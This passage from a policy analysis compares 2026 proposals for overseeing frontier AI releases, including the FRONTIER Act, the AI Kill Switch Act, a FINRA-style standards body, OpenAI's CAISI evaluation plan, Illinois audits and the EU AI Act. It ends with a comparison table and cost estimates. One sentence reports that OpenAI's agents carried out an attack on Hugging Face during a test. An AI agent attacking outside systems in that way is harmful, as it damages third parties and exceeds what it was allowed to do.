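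The word "imminent" is hard to apply in both bills. Suppose a verifier finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a virus, but nobody has yet tried. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which does little to clarify whether this case qualifies. Both bills seem better suited to an attack in progress than to a dangerous ability that someone might use next year.

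The other main dispute is over the effect on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act derives, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer. In November, Trahan was revising it to displace only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, so the final bill may look quite different.

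A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents were in a test and used an unreleased model.

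### An industry-funded standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind head Hassabis proposed a different kind of gatekeeper, an AI standards body. Its model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. The standards body would set tests, run them with federal agencies and national laboratories, and update them perhaps every quarter. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

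Developers would at first share their models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the scheme would become a form of licensing, and a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could sell it in the United States. The scheme would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt startups and universities with less capable models.

The order makes sense in the worked example, where licensing is worth having only after reviewers have become good enough. But Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective. Developers might keep finding faults in the tests to postpone the compulsory stage, and officials might declare the tests effective early because they wanted the power.

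Industry funding would let the body pay experts salaries that governments usually can't and buy enough computing power for large tests. It would also make the body dependent on the companies it judged. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests eventually, but Google DeepMind would still help fund the body that examined its models. Axios notes that certification could also favour large developers over startups.

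TechCentral also objected that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models, and that such a body would not remove the government's power to impose export controls outside the agreed process. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He also worried that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act.

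The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg in July that, under the plan, an independent regulator with industry input would vet models and report to the SEC. Officials hoped to satisfy both financial firms worried about hacking and technology companies frustrated by improvised government orders. People outside both industries who were at risk from a dangerous model had no obvious representative in these talks. The reports left open what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and whether it could stop a release. By October the administration was rejecting calls for more oversight, according to The Business Times.

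### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make government testing compulsory but leave the decision to release with the developer. Once CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough staff and equipment, it would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

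OpenAI also wants yearly audits and protection for whistleblowers. Approved outside experts would periodically assess developers' internal models and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, which a test before release could miss.

This is disclosure with much better evidence, because officials would test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's summary. In the worked example, suppose the evaluation adds 2 for delay, as a licence does, to the 0.5 for reporting. If public findings led developers to fix enough problems to avert half the harm, the total would be 12.5, slightly better than competent licensing at 12.9. If developers mostly ignored the findings and still averted only a quarter of the harm, the total would be 17.5, worse than ordinary disclosure.

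Khan argues that the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity, which developers would strain further by releasing models more often. She also warns that Congress could override state laws at once, while the tests and qualified assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on might take years to develop, so neither system would work properly in the meantime. She recommends giving a regulator the unredacted reports so that it could check whether the public versions were complete.

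OpenAI has a clear interest in keeping control of its releases and in facing one set of national rules. It has taken a similar position on state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised Illinois for requiring independent verification but warned against states conducting highly technical reviews. His argument that federal experts have better access to classified information is reasonable, but following it would also spare OpenAI from state testing of its models while the federal government had no power to block those models.

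### Audits in Illinois and the European power to restrict

Illinois's frontier AI law will require audits from 2028. An auditor can catch a developer that never ran a test it promised, a failure that officials reading a report might miss. But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the rules the developer has to follow. Khan makes this criticism of the similar audits in OpenAI's plan, which would check whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

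States may go further. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* mentions accreditation for auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside evaluations as possible next steps. A Massachusetts proposal would have independent evaluators assess models for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Evaluations on a fixed schedule can also reach models that a developer hasn't released, if the law covers them.

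The EU combines disclosure duties with powers to test and restrict models, so the Commission can act on what it learns without a separate law. But developers can still put a model on the market before officials examine it, so the arrangement protects Europeans only if the AI Office notices a danger quickly.

| Design | Who tests | Who sees the evidence | What happens by default | Who can stop a release |
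|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer and independent evaluator | Evaluator sees everything relevant; public sees redacted reports | Release goes ahead | Government agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Anthropic's October draft | Developer and registered evaluator | Evaluator; Commerce Department hears of imminent risks | Release goes ahead | Federal judge, at the department's request |
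| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Developer; licensed verifier for the largest companies | Verifier sees unredacted records; officials receive reports | Release goes ahead | Secretary of Commerce |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The body and its government partners | Release goes ahead at first; later it needs a pass | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing a model |
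| US plan based on FINRA | New regulator, by methods not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer and CAISI | CAISI; developer publishes the findings | Release goes ahead after the evaluation or the deadline | Nobody |
| Illinois audits | Auditor checks compliance | Auditor; the developer's safety disclosures are public | Release goes ahead | Nobody through the audit itself |
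| EU AI Act | Developer and outside experts; AI Office if necessary | AI Office, on request | Release goes ahead | European Commission, in serious cases |

Only the later stage of Hassabis's plan would put the burden of proof on the developer before every release. The other settled designs allow a model to be released unless somebody objects, so they need a source of information that doesn't depend entirely on the developer. The FRONTIER Act has such a source for about five companies. OpenAI's plan also has one, but gives nobody the power to use it against an unwilling developer.

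### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that most such laws use the wrong test to decide which models to cover. A law that applies to models above a certain amount of training computation assumes that this amount is a good guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each problem, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet its training computation almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

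Even measuring the computation is difficult. A developer might use one model to produce training data for another, and officials would have to decide whether to count the computation used for both. They would also need rules for training runs that failed and had to restart. If a developer used a large model to find a more efficient design for a small one, the small model might be just as dangerous but fall outside the law.

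Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development each year. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Regulators would look at a company's activities as a whole, including how it protected its algorithmic secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. The law could require such a company either to disclose its practices or to obtain a licence, and they take no position on which. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper, which represents only the two writers' views.

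A spending threshold could miss a small company that cheaply copies an expensive model's abilities, and a revenue threshold would miss a rich company with nothing yet to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a developer reportedly worth $32 billion with almost no public information about its work. The FRONTIER Act bases basic reporting duties on computing power and adds revenue and spending tests for heavier duties, which covers more cases than any single measure would.

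Company-wide rules matter most if much of the danger comes before release. If half the expected harm in the worked example arose during training or internal use, reviewers who catch 60% of dangerous models at release would avert only 30% of the harm, and licensing would cost 18.9 instead of 12.9. Disclosure would still cost 15.5 if it averted a quarter of the harm at both stages. A company licence or a duty to report on internal models would cover the earlier stage too. But officials would then have to judge a company's procedures, and estimating how much harm those prevent is even harder than interpreting a test score.
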